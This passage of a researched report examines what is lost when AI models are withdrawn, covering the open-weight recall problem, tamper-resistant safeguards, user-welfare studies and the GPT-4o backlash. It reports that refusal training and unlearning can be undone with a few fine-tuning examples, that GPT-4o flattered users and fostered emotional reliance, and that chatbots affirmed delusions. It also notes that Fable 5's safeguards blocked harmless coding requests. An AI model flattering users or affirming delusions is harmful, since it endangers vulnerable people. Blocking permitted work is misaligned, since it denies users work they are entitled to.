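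Production of compressed copies is also concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of those 10a Labs counted. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. These figures suggest that a few hosting sites could make the models much less convenient to get, at least until other accounts took over, although 10a Labs emphasises how well the supply withstands enforcement.

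The effect of a removal also depends on the model's size. Most people can use the largest open-weight models only through hosting companies, and would lose a model if those companies all dropped it. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Small models can be run without a hosting company. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that runs on consumer graphics cards and laptops. The share of harm that survives a removal, k, may therefore be well below 1 for a very large model that attracts casual misuse, but it will be close to 1 for a small model, or for any model that a capable group has already stored.

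### Safeguards meant to survive modification

If a developer cannot take a model back, it can try to publish one that is difficult to misuse in the first place. The safeguard then has to hold up against people who can change the weights. Researchers have tried several kinds:

- External filters. A separate program checks requests and answers. Anyone who runs their own copy can leave it out, although it still helps honest users avoid accidents.
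- Refusal training. The developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo this, and that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it by accident.
- Unlearning. The developer tries to erase dangerous knowledge after the main training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which ten examples on unrelated subjects were enough, which suggests that the knowledge had been there all along.
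- Tamper-resistant training. The developer trains the model so that later attempts to retrain it for harm will fail. Inventors of such methods often report that they withstand thousands of harmful examples. When other teams attack them, according to Casper and colleagues, the best hold out for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each step being one small adjustment of the weights.
- Data filtering. The developer removes dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it.

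Data filtering has produced the best results. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that it can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

Filtering has limits. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works better for whole fields of science, such as the biology behind biological weapons, than for simple tendencies such as producing toxic text. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. A model that knows nothing about a subject can still answer questions about it if the user gives it a textbook. It is also unclear whether filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity, since both use much the same knowledge.

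Ten times as much fine-tuning may still be a small amount. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Getting suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but researchers do not know how much bigger.

Researchers also do not agree on how to measure resistance to tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because studies use different attacks and different measures of success. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of modification to 21 open-weight models. Developers publish little about their own tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm as a test before release. OpenAI said that the resulting versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. This is useful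 evidence about the methods OpenAI tried, but people can keep trying new ones as long as copies exist.

Tse and colleagues still list durable safeguards among the unsolved problems. Filtering probably does best because the developer never releases the dangerous capability. With every other method on the list, the developer releases it and then tries to keep users away from it. Some researchers are trying to go further by training particular capabilities into separate modules that the developer can leave out of the published version, but so far they have managed this only at small scale.

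### What a hosted model leaves behind

Withdrawing a hosted model does not undo everything either. Users keep the answers they have already received, and a competitor can copy the model through distillation, which means sending it many requests, saving the answers and training a second model to produce similar ones. The second model keeps running after the provider shuts down the first. If the competitor has published the second model's weights, neither company can take them back.

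Providers' terms of use can forbid using their models to train copies. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) predicted that developers would go to court over such terms, partly because competitors were using their models for training. A court could award damages or order a company to stop selling the copy, but it could not recover weights that other people had already downloaded.

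A provider still loses control more slowly and less completely through distillation than by publishing weights. The competitor needs a capable model to start from and enough answers to train it on, and its copy may pick up some abilities and miss others. The provider can also limit how many requests each customer makes and close suspicious accounts. Competitors can collect far fewer answers from a model withdrawn after three days than from one withdrawn after a year. So k starts near zero for a hosted model and rises the longer the model stays available, whereas for an open-weight model it may be high within hours.

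Discoveries made with a model also remain after it is withdrawn. Someone who used it to find a flaw in a widely used program still knows about the flaw. Good discoveries last too, since a repaired program stays repaired and a mathematical proof stays valid. What users have already learned therefore raises both k and b, and whether this helps or hurts depends on what they used the model for.

### Marginal risk and the value of permanence

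Tse and colleagues point out that if a new open-weight model only does what existing models can already do, publishing it adds little harm, and so does being unable to take it back. In tests after the Fable 5 recall, for example, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that closing access "displaces the security problem" to places that are harder to see and govern. It compares weights to encryption software, which spreads instantly, and proposes that governments control the chips that models run on instead.

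Permanence also benefits users. When a company retires a model, users of the hosted version have to bear S or L, but a user who has a copy and the hardware to run it does not. *When the Model Retires* (2026) searched public software projects for code changes that replaced retiring models and found 5,139 matches in 4,544 projects, though its own checks showed that many were not genuine.

Researchers want models to remain available and unchanged so that they can repeat earlier work. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, cite a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's results on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the work on them. An open-weight model stays the same for anyone who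 has the file. Even so, Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to store their own copy, because the public one may disappear. The redistribution that prevents a recall also protects researchers from losing access to the model.

The weakness in the argument from marginal risk is that a developer estimates the risk at release, but people keep improving the model afterwards. They can fine-tune it, connect it to new tools or give it more time to reason. Casper and colleagues report that longer reasoning and fine-tuning on a few examples have made models significantly more capable than advertised. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from it. If such a group publishes its version, people with no special skill can download it.

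An open-weight model's marginal risk depends on what other tools are available. Defenders of openness can argue that if better tools reach the public every few months, last year's model may add less risk each year, even though people keep modifying it. This is often true. But if the providers of hosted models tighten their safeguards on a dangerous capability or withdraw it, the old open-weight model may become the easiest way to get that capability. Its marginal risk would then rise even if nobody had changed the model.

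Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can also add up. If ten releases each raise the existing risk by 2%, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the total risk ends up about 22% higher (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). Comparing each release only with the previous one hides this cumulative increase, so someone also has to compare each release with a fixed starting point. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. They would reserve the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and ask for only simple checks on open-weight models well below the frontier.

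## How much do people lose when an AI tool they work with is taken away?

When a company withdraws a hosted model, users lose the benefit B, which they would also have lacked if the company had never released it. Withdrawal leaves them worse off than non-release by the switching cost S plus the felt loss L.

The extra loss from withdrawing an AI tool, compared with never having had it, is easy to overestimate. Suppose a translator finishes 10 pages a day without AI, 16 with it, and only 9 after she loses it. Her output has fallen by 7 pages a day, but it is only 1 page below the 10 she would finish if she had never had the tool. Researchers who compare only her output with AI and her output after losing it will put the extra loss at 7 pages instead of 1.

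### Why owners ask for more than buyers will pay

The best-known evidence on how strongly people feel a loss comes from an experiment with coffee mugs. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave a mug to every second student in a class of 44 at Cornell University and let the owners sell to the others. Since chance decided who got a mug, about half of the students who liked the mugs most should have started without one, so 11 mugs should have been sold. In four rounds of trading, students sold 4, 1, 2 and 2 mugs. The typical owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, and the typical buyer would pay at most $2.75.

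Economists call this the endowment effect: people value a thing more once they own it. The usual explanation is loss aversion, meaning that the owner weighs losing the mug more heavily than the buyer weighs gaining it. Confusion about the rules can't explain the result, because the same students had just traded tokens redeemable for a fixed sum of money almost exactly as often as standard theory predicts.

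Another experiment in the series more closely matches the difference between withdrawing a model and never releasing it. The researchers divided 77 students into sellers, who owned a mug, buyers, who could buy one, and choosers, who could take either a mug or cash. Sellers and choosers faced the same options, since each would go home with a mug or with money. Yet the median seller wanted $7.12 to give up the mug, while the median chooser preferred cash once the amount reached $3.12. The median buyer offered $2.87. A chooser is like a customer who has never had a model, and a seller is like one who is about to lose it. The $4 difference between the seller's and chooser's valuations corresponds to L, and it exceeds what the mug was worth to the chooser.

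That ratio should not be applied to AI models, because the students had owned their mugs for only minutes and nobody forced them to sell. Kahneman and colleagues also say the effect should disappear when a perfect substitute is available for less. When Fable 5 went offline, its users still had Opus 4.8, an imperfect substitute that did much the same work. In informal trials, the effect also seemed weaker when people were promised a good for later than when they were given it. A company that announces a model and then shelves it may therefore make people feel some loss, though probably less than if it had released the model and then switched it off.

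The cause of the effect is still in dispute. *Experimenting with the Coase theorem* offers four explanations for the low number of trades. Only one of them, the endowment effect, conflicts with the Coase theorem, which holds that if trading is free, the final outcome doesn't depend on who owned a good at the start.

### Sticking with what one has

People also favour an option simply because it is already in place. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions, including how to invest an inheritance. Some students read that they had inherited cash and could choose among four investments. Others read that much of the money was already in one of the four and that moving it would cost almost nothing. When all the options were new, 32% chose municipal bonds. The share rose to 47% when the money was already in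 those bonds and fell to 21% when it was in another investment.

Across all the questions, if a share *n* of the students would have chosen an option in a neutral choice, about 0.17 + 0.83*n* chose it when it was the status quo. An even split between two options would therefore become about 59 to 41 in favor of the status quo. The students had no money at stake, but *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the scenarios with more than 600 Americans and found strong support for the bias in three.

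Another of the original questions measured the bias in rent. Some students imagined that they ran a consulting firm and could move from an old office building to a newer, better-placed one, with the new landlord paying for the move. Others imagined the reverse move. On a common scale, the first group would pay about 10% more in rent to get the better building, while the second wanted a cut of about 22% to give it up.

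### When resistance is reasonable

People who resist a change may still be acting rationally. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that keeping the status quo is rational if the cost of switching exceeds the gain. It can also be rational if nobody knows how well the alternative will work, or if finding out takes more time than it is worth. A company that has spent months testing its prompts on one model knows where that model fails. A rival model with better scores might fail elsewhere, and the company would have to test everything again to find out.

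The experiments excluded such costs by design, but outside the laboratory they are hard to separate from bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied the health insurance of some 9,000 Harvard employees. Of those who joined in 1986, 9.8% chose the traditional Blue Cross plan, while 31% of those who joined earlier had it. Older people liked the plan more, but the gap remained within each age group. Only about 3% of employees changed plans in a typical year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser concluded that long-standing employees were staying with a plan they would no longer have picked.

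However, many of them may have had a good reason to stay. Most of the newer plans limited the choice of doctor, so changing could mean leaving a doctor who had known the family for years. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version that kept the free choice of doctor, 466 employees (about 5% of the total) moved to it in the first year, including some who had ignored the other new plans. Samuelson and Zeckhauser think the familiar name helped too, but switching costs explain the example at least as well as bias does. If AI users behave similarly, they will resist losing a model much less when their prompts, files and connected software work with the next one.

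The distinction between switching costs and felt losses also matters for deciding what to do. A provider can reduce switching costs by helping customers move, but economists disagree about whether felt losses should count at all.

### What users would want to be paid

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults who use tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The survey showed each person one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random, and asked whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange. The researchers used the answers to estimate the smallest payment people would accept, known as willingness to accept.

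| Survey | Average per month | Median per month |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $98 | about $3.40 |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | about $11.50 |

The gap between the average and the median is more informative than either figure. In March 2026, half of all users would have gone without any AI for a month for the price of a cheap lunch, while 12% refused even $500. The average counts any loss above $500 as $500, so it may be too low. The median was about $37 higher for frequent users than for infrequent ones. Removing AI would therefore matter little to many people and a great deal to some, which a regulator would miss by considering only the typical user or only the loudest complaints.

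The figures have risen quickly from a median of only 52 cents in a smaller survey in December 2024. The increase supports the forecast by O'Brien and colleagues that withdrawals would get harder as people came to depend on AI, but it has not been steady. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the total value to American users grew from $172 billion a year in March 2026 to $183 billion in July. More people were using the tools, but the amount each user would accept to give them up had fallen slightly.

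Willingness to accept combines B, S and L, so it can't show how much worse withdrawal is than non-release. A user who wants $124.50 may be thinking of the work AI would do that month, the trouble of managing without it, or the annoyance of having it taken away. To separate these, researchers could treat people who have never used AI like the choosers in the mug experiments, offering them either a month's access or cash, and compare their answers with those of users. The two groups would still differ, since people who have avoided AI for years probably expect less from it.

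The survey was also hypothetical. Respondents imagined losing every AI tool at once, whereas a recall usually removes one model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI. People who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than people who used one, which the researchers say may mean that the average user can easily replace one tool with another. If so, the loss from a single withdrawal should be far below $124.50 a month.

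### The developers who lost Fable 5

The recall of Fable 5 lets researchers test that prediction with records of actual work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 software developers who had used the model during its three days on sale and who worked on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Programmers on GitHub propose changes to a project through pull requests, which someone with permission then merges or rejects. Anthropic's coding tool can add a line to the pull request naming the model used, so Hua could see who had used Fable 5 and when they stopped.

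Merge rates can change for many reasons, such as holidays or a busy week, so Hua compared the 297 Fable users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison group's change from the Fable users' change over the same days. The result is the effect of the recall if the two groups' merge rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Hua also adjusted for lasting differences between individual developers. The main estimate is the average of two differences, ½(β₁ + β₃). Here β₁ is how much higher the Fable users' merge rate was before the recall than during it, and β₃ is how much higher it was after the model's return than during the recall, both relative to the comparison group.

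| Period in 2026 | Share of requests naming Fable 5 | Requests merged within 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 9 June, before release | None | 92.7% |
| 9 to 12 June, on sale | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| 15 to 30 June, switched off | 0.9% | 91.8% |
| 2 to 15 July, restored | 26.9% | 90.5% |

The middle column covers requests that credit Claude, and the last covers everything the 297 developers proposed. Nearly all of them stopped using Fable 5 within a day of the order, and most of their work moved to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard test of coding ability. Yet having Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points only (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect could easily be zero. The developers didn't slow down either. They opened an average of 4.8 requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the recall and 5.2 afterwards.

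Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do. This is plausible, and data from five other model upgrades in 2026 support it. When developers moved to a newer model, their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), although the newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on the coding test in the upgrades with available scores.

Hua also compared the recall with the two weeks before the release, to check the method. This comparison is more useful for judging withdrawal against non-release, because the developers had not yet had Fable 5. Relative to the comparison group, their merge rate was 2.6 points lower before the release than during the recall, with an interval from 6.2 points lower to 1.1 points higher. So there is no sign that losing the model left them worse off than never having had it, and any such harm to the merge rate was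 probably no more than about one point.

The merge rate is a crude measure, however. About 92% of requests were merged during the recall, which left little room for improvement, and a gain of 4.3 points would have roughly halved the share not merged. In a sample of 2,019 requests, the developers had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied, but not whether the code was good or how long it took to write. If the weaker model needed three attempts where Fable 5 had needed one, the developer would have lost time, but the merge rate might not have changed.

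Hua also left out the weekend straight after the shutdown, because requests from those days could contain code written earlier with Fable 5. That is sensible for comparing the two models, but it removes the days when people would have been changing settings and redoing interrupted work, which may be when most of the disruption from switching occurred. Only about 1% of merged requests written with Anthropic's coding tool name a model in the way Hua's method requires, so developers who work differently may have had a different experience.

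The slow return to Fable 5 is harder to explain. Part of the drop from 82.3% to 26.9% comes from a single developer, whose custom footer credited Claude without naming a model. Among July requests that named a model, about 41% named Fable 5, still half the earlier share. Status quo bias would predict this, since people were used to Opus 4.8 by July. But Fable 5 had also become less attractive. Its new safeguards blocked more harmless coding requests, subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, Anthropic had released Sonnet 5 on 30 June, and the novelty of launch week had gone. Hua's data cannot separate these causes, but they do show that even a short recall can greatly reduce a model's use after it is restored.

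### Italy without ChatGPT

A developer who loses Fable 5 can switch to Opus 4.8, so losing one model should hurt less than losing AI altogether. The closest large test of a total loss came in April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Even then, Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool, and could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location.

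Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 GitHub users. They found that Italian developers were about 50% less likely to publish a new version of their software in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, but then recovered. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer and only on one of four measures of activity. Searches for VPNs jumped at the same time, so Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had probably spent the time getting around the ban.

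Kreitmeir and Raschky's later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaces that draft and reaches a different conclusion. They compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it. They found no significant change in overall output, apart from a small fall in the number of users who resolved reported problems. Less experienced Italians were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and projects accepted more of what they proposed. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners code with faults they could not spot, or it may have distracted them.

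*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over 16 weeks instead of two. It compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal and found that Italians' productivity fell by 6.4% when they lost ChatGPT. Beginners lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found. When ChatGPT came back, activity such as reviewing and discussing other people's code rose by 9.6%.

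Four working days, especially just before Easter, is a short time to judge software projects that take weeks, so the longer study is probably the better guide to ordinary work. But over a longer period, it is also more likely that something else happened in Italy that did not happen in France or Portugal. A fall of several per cent is believable, but the 50% in the first draft is not a good estimate of how much people lose when ChatGPT is taken away.

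It is also unclear how much of the 6.4% drop developers would have avoided if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it in November 2022, and Bonabi and colleagues' data begin about eight weeks before the ban, when Italian developers already had it. Developers may have fallen back only to their autumn 2022 level, in which case the whole 6.4% was a benefit they would also have missed without the release. Or they may have fallen below that level. GitHub's public records go back far enough for researchers to check. The clearest example of a loss that would not have occurred without the release is the hours people spent setting up VPNs, which were mostly over within days.

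### Losing the skill as well as the tool

Taking an AI tool away is more likely to do lasting harm if people became worse at working without it while they had it. The best-known evidence that this can happen to experts is a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. It covered four Polish centres where doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious areas on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

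Unlike the Italian studies, this comparison includes a measurement from before people had the tool. The doctors were 6 percentage points below their earlier level, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If AI caused the fall, a hospital that switched the system off would for a time find fewer adenomas than if it had never bought the system, and some patients could die as a result.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals without AI, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could account for some of the fall. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, because each doctor had already done more than 2,000 examinations. The doctors alternated between examinations with and without the system, and may have paid less attention on the days when it was off. Doctors who knew it was never coming back might readjust within weeks, but the study did not follow them long enough without AI to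 find out.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. All of them then took an exam without AI. Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in the practice sessions than those without AI, but 17% lower on the exam. Pupils who had practised with the hint-giving version did about as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI.

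Because the researchers assigned the tools at random, the 17% is a fairly direct estimate of how far below the no-AI level people can fall. The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so people can underestimate their loss as well as overestimate it. A user may lose a skill without noticing, or complain bitterly about losing a model they could replace in an afternoon.

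The pupils, though, had failed to learn the mathematics rather than forgotten it, and they could still learn it by practising without the chatbot. A young programmer who has worked with AI from the first day may also have no earlier level of unaided skill to return to. The loss from withdrawal would then be the training that such people missed, and it would grow with every year that new workers learned the job this way.

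Bonabi and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about programmers. During the Italian ban, developers took up new programming languages 8.4% less, which the researchers interpret as evidence that ChatGPT had been helping them acquire skills. But the study measured the use of new languages, and a developer can write in one with ChatGPT's help without being able to write in it alone. An exam without AI, like the one in Turkey, would measure how well developers can use a new language on their own.

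## Why did users fight the retirement of GPT-4o?

Most developers who lost Fable 5 went back to an older model. But when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, thousands of people protested, and the company restored it within days. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026 and did not reverse that decision. The two removals show that the felt loss L can change a company's decision, but that its influence can fade.

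### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default and took GPT-4o away from most users without warning. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

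Complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit almost at once, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some users had lost a tool they worked with, while others felt bereaved. In a post that received 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. On Sunday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the model would return. He wrote that people seemed more strongly attached to particular AI models than to earlier technologies, and that suddenly removing models they depended on in their workflows had been a mistake.

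OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying subscribers, but those who chose it did not always get it. On 2 September OpenAI announced a router that could override the user's choice and send a sensitive conversation to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the switch could happen partway through an emotional conversation. From 3 October, the router sent such conversations to an updated version of GPT-5 instead, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

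OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as it had announced on 29 January (OpenAI, 2026). The model has lasted longer in the API. A version tuned for chat was due to end there on 16 February, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, or on 17 February, according to Wu. Two older versions, from August and November 2024, will run until 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI's list of shutdown dates. So in December 2026 API users can still talk to GPT-4o, but not to the last version used in ChatGPT, because OpenAI never offered a fixed copy of it.

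### Work, attachment and choice

Users who wanted GPT-4o back expressed attachment to it about twice as often as they described depending on it for work, although the mistake Altman admitted to concerned workflows. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both.

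Nearly 59% of the posts fitted none of the ten themes. A post that only demands the model back gives a researcher little basis for assigning a theme. Of the 611 posts that did fit a theme, 402 (about 66%) expressed attachment.

The complaints about work mostly concern switching costs. People had learned GPT-4o's quirks and built up prompts and routines that suited it, and expected to have to start again. One user who ran a creative business called losing the model without notice "a huge blow". Others said GPT-5 was less creative and less pleasant to deal with. This complaint is about the lost benefit B, and someone who had only read about GPT-4o could have made it too.

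Many users also resented having no say. Lai concludes that the forced loss of choice was a catalyst that turned separate grievances into a collective protest about rights. To test this, Lai used word lists to score each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described lost choice, then compared the scores with how often the posts mentioned rights, consent or a voice in decisions. But people who write that a company forced something on them will often mention their rights too, so finding both in a post is weak evidence of what started the protest. Lai treats the results as associations rather than causes.

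The protest continued after OpenAI restored the option in August, which suggests that lack of choice was not the whole complaint. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag, in many languages, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort them by theme, reason and demand. Wu found that people were also arguing about how GPT-4o changed while still in service, whether the replacements were adequate and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. Choice may have remained an issue because the rerouting overrode the selection that subscribers had just regained.

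Both studies refer to the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, when a dissatisfied customer leaves, and voice, when the customer stays and complains. The distinction helps explain why people fought instead of cancelling. A programmer who dislikes a new model can move to a competitor that does the job as well. Somebody who wants GPT-4o can't get it from Google or Anthropic, so leaving OpenAI would mean giving up on getting it back.

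The reasons people gave also varied by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts, nearly all from X, written on 8 and 9 August 2025. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, a gap too wide to be chance (odds ratio 5.9, 95% confidence interval 2.9 to 12.1). The English posts more often contained jokes, insults or criticism of the company. Naito attributes the gap to culture, on the theory that Japanese people define themselves more through their relationships. That may be right, but Naito did not adjust for other differences between the groups. The Japanese users who post about ChatGPT on X may be older, lonelier or keener on chatting than the English-speaking ones.

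Naito's 38% is also well above Lai's 27%, though both figures describe English posts, mostly from X, in the same week. Naito searched for the model's name and Lai for the protest hashtag, and they defined "attachment" differently, so both percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

### How many users were attached?

Users who preferred GPT-5, or who never noticed the change, had no reason to post under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai's 27% is therefore a share of protest posts and can't be used to estimate the share of ChatGPT users who were attached to GPT-4o. It also isn't a share of protesters, because the 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and someone who posted twenty times is counted twenty times.

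People on X also write for an audience and may make their grief sound stronger or wittier than it is. Some will have deleted their posts before Wu collected them. None of the three studies followed the same people over time, so they can't show whether someone who wrote that they couldn't stop crying still felt that way a month later. To learn what makes users fight a withdrawal, researchers would also have to study people who used GPT-4o just as much but didn't protest its retirement.

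OpenAI said in January that only 0.1% of all users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that small share could still be many people. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Platformer. If only 100 million of them used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% would be 100,000 people, more than 250 times the number of accounts in Lai's sample.

The 0.1% figure also understates how many people wanted the model, because most users could not choose it. If one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the option. The other subscribers would have included some who liked GPT-4o but gave up on it after the router kept replacing it. OpenAI presents the figure as evidence that people had moved on. Most probably had, but the company had spent six months making GPT-5 and its successors easier to choose.

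### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many protesters said GPT-4o had been warm and its successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten turns each, about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and a teenager looking for an AI friend. The researchers ran each conversation five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, using the same user messages, and an automated system scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

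| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy are small enough to be chance (p = 0.115), but the differences in noticing a crisis and holding back advice are not. In a conversation with a child who was harming themselves, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for noticing the crisis during the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-5-mini did worse at holding back advice, scoring 7.64 to GPT-4o's 9.68 when the user was having panic attacks. Keeman and Keeman think users mistook this change for a loss of empathy.

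The study does not settle whether users were wrong. It tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, whereas people who paid for GPT-4o were comparing it with GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. Every model had instructions to be warm, and the typical empathy score was 9 out of 10, which left little room for differences. An AI model did the scoring, and Keeman and Keeman cite research in which superficial features such as an apologetic tone heavily swayed AI judges.

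More importantly, a scripted conversation of ten turns cannot reproduce a year of talking to the same model. A patient can miss their old doctor even if the new one is just as kind. If users missed GPT-4o in the same way, the loss came from their history with the model, and no rival could have made up for it on the first day, however well it scored. This part of the loss is the clearest case of L, since nobody could have felt it if OpenAI had never released GPT-4o.

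### Grief after Replika and Soulmate

People had reacted similarly to changes in companion apps, which are made specifically for friendship or romance. In 2023 the company behind one such app, Replika, removed erotic role-play. The app kept working, but according to a case study that Lai summarises, many users took the change as the death of their companion. They felt grief and betrayal, and argued over whether a company should be able to alter a relationship without asking the people in it.

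Users' attachment could be very strong. Keeman and Keeman cite a Harvard Business School study in which Replika users were more satisfied with their AI companion than with their close friends, and ranked only close family higher. About 37% of them called it a partner. Even limiting one feature can therefore take away what some users came for.

Banks, a researcher who studied users of the companion app Soulmate, found that they described its shutdown as a deletion, a departure or a death. How they coped depended on what they thought the companion was. Those who saw it as an idea or a personality that could move sometimes tried to "reincarnate" it by recreating its character on another service, while those who thought it existed only in Soulmate mourned it as gone for good.

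Banks's finding suggests that L depends partly on what users can take with them. If they can move a character, a shared history and a way of talking to another model, they may spend an evening rebuilding the character instead of losing a relationship. This would help GPT-4o's users less if, as many of them believed, the character came from the model itself and instructions could not reproduce it.

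Researchers disagree about how quickly people become attached to AI companions. Lai reports Banks's view that deep attachment can develop quickly once people confide in a companion. Wu cites a study that followed 25 Replika users for 12 weeks and found that most relationships grew gradually, with large differences between people. If gradual attachment is more typical, a company has weeks or months to withdraw a companion before most users become attached, though a few will become attached almost at once.

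None of this shows that people ended up worse off than if they had never used a companion chatbot. A user who was lonely, spent a happy year with Replika and is now lonely again has lost a benefit, but they are worse off than before only if the grief outweighs that year or if they let friendships lapse because the chatbot was easier company. Losing friendships this way would resemble the loss of unaided skill in doctors who work with AI. To find out whether users end up worse off, researchers would have to measure their wellbeing and friendships before they start using a companion and again some months after it is gone.

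### When the attractive trait is also the harmful one

The warmth, agreement and constant availability that make people fond of a chatbot can also harm them. Platformer describes two newspaper investigations from August 2025. The Wall Street Journal analysed 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. The New York Times reviewed 300 hours of one man's chats, during which he briefly became convinced that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chats thought he was having a manic episode with psychotic features.

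The Journal's conversations went back to May 2023, a year before GPT-4o existed, so that model can't account for all of them. Dozens of cases in 96,000 is also a small share. But OpenAI itself has said that GPT-5 flatters users less than GPT-4o did and, as Wu notes, that it causes less unhealthy emotional reliance. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

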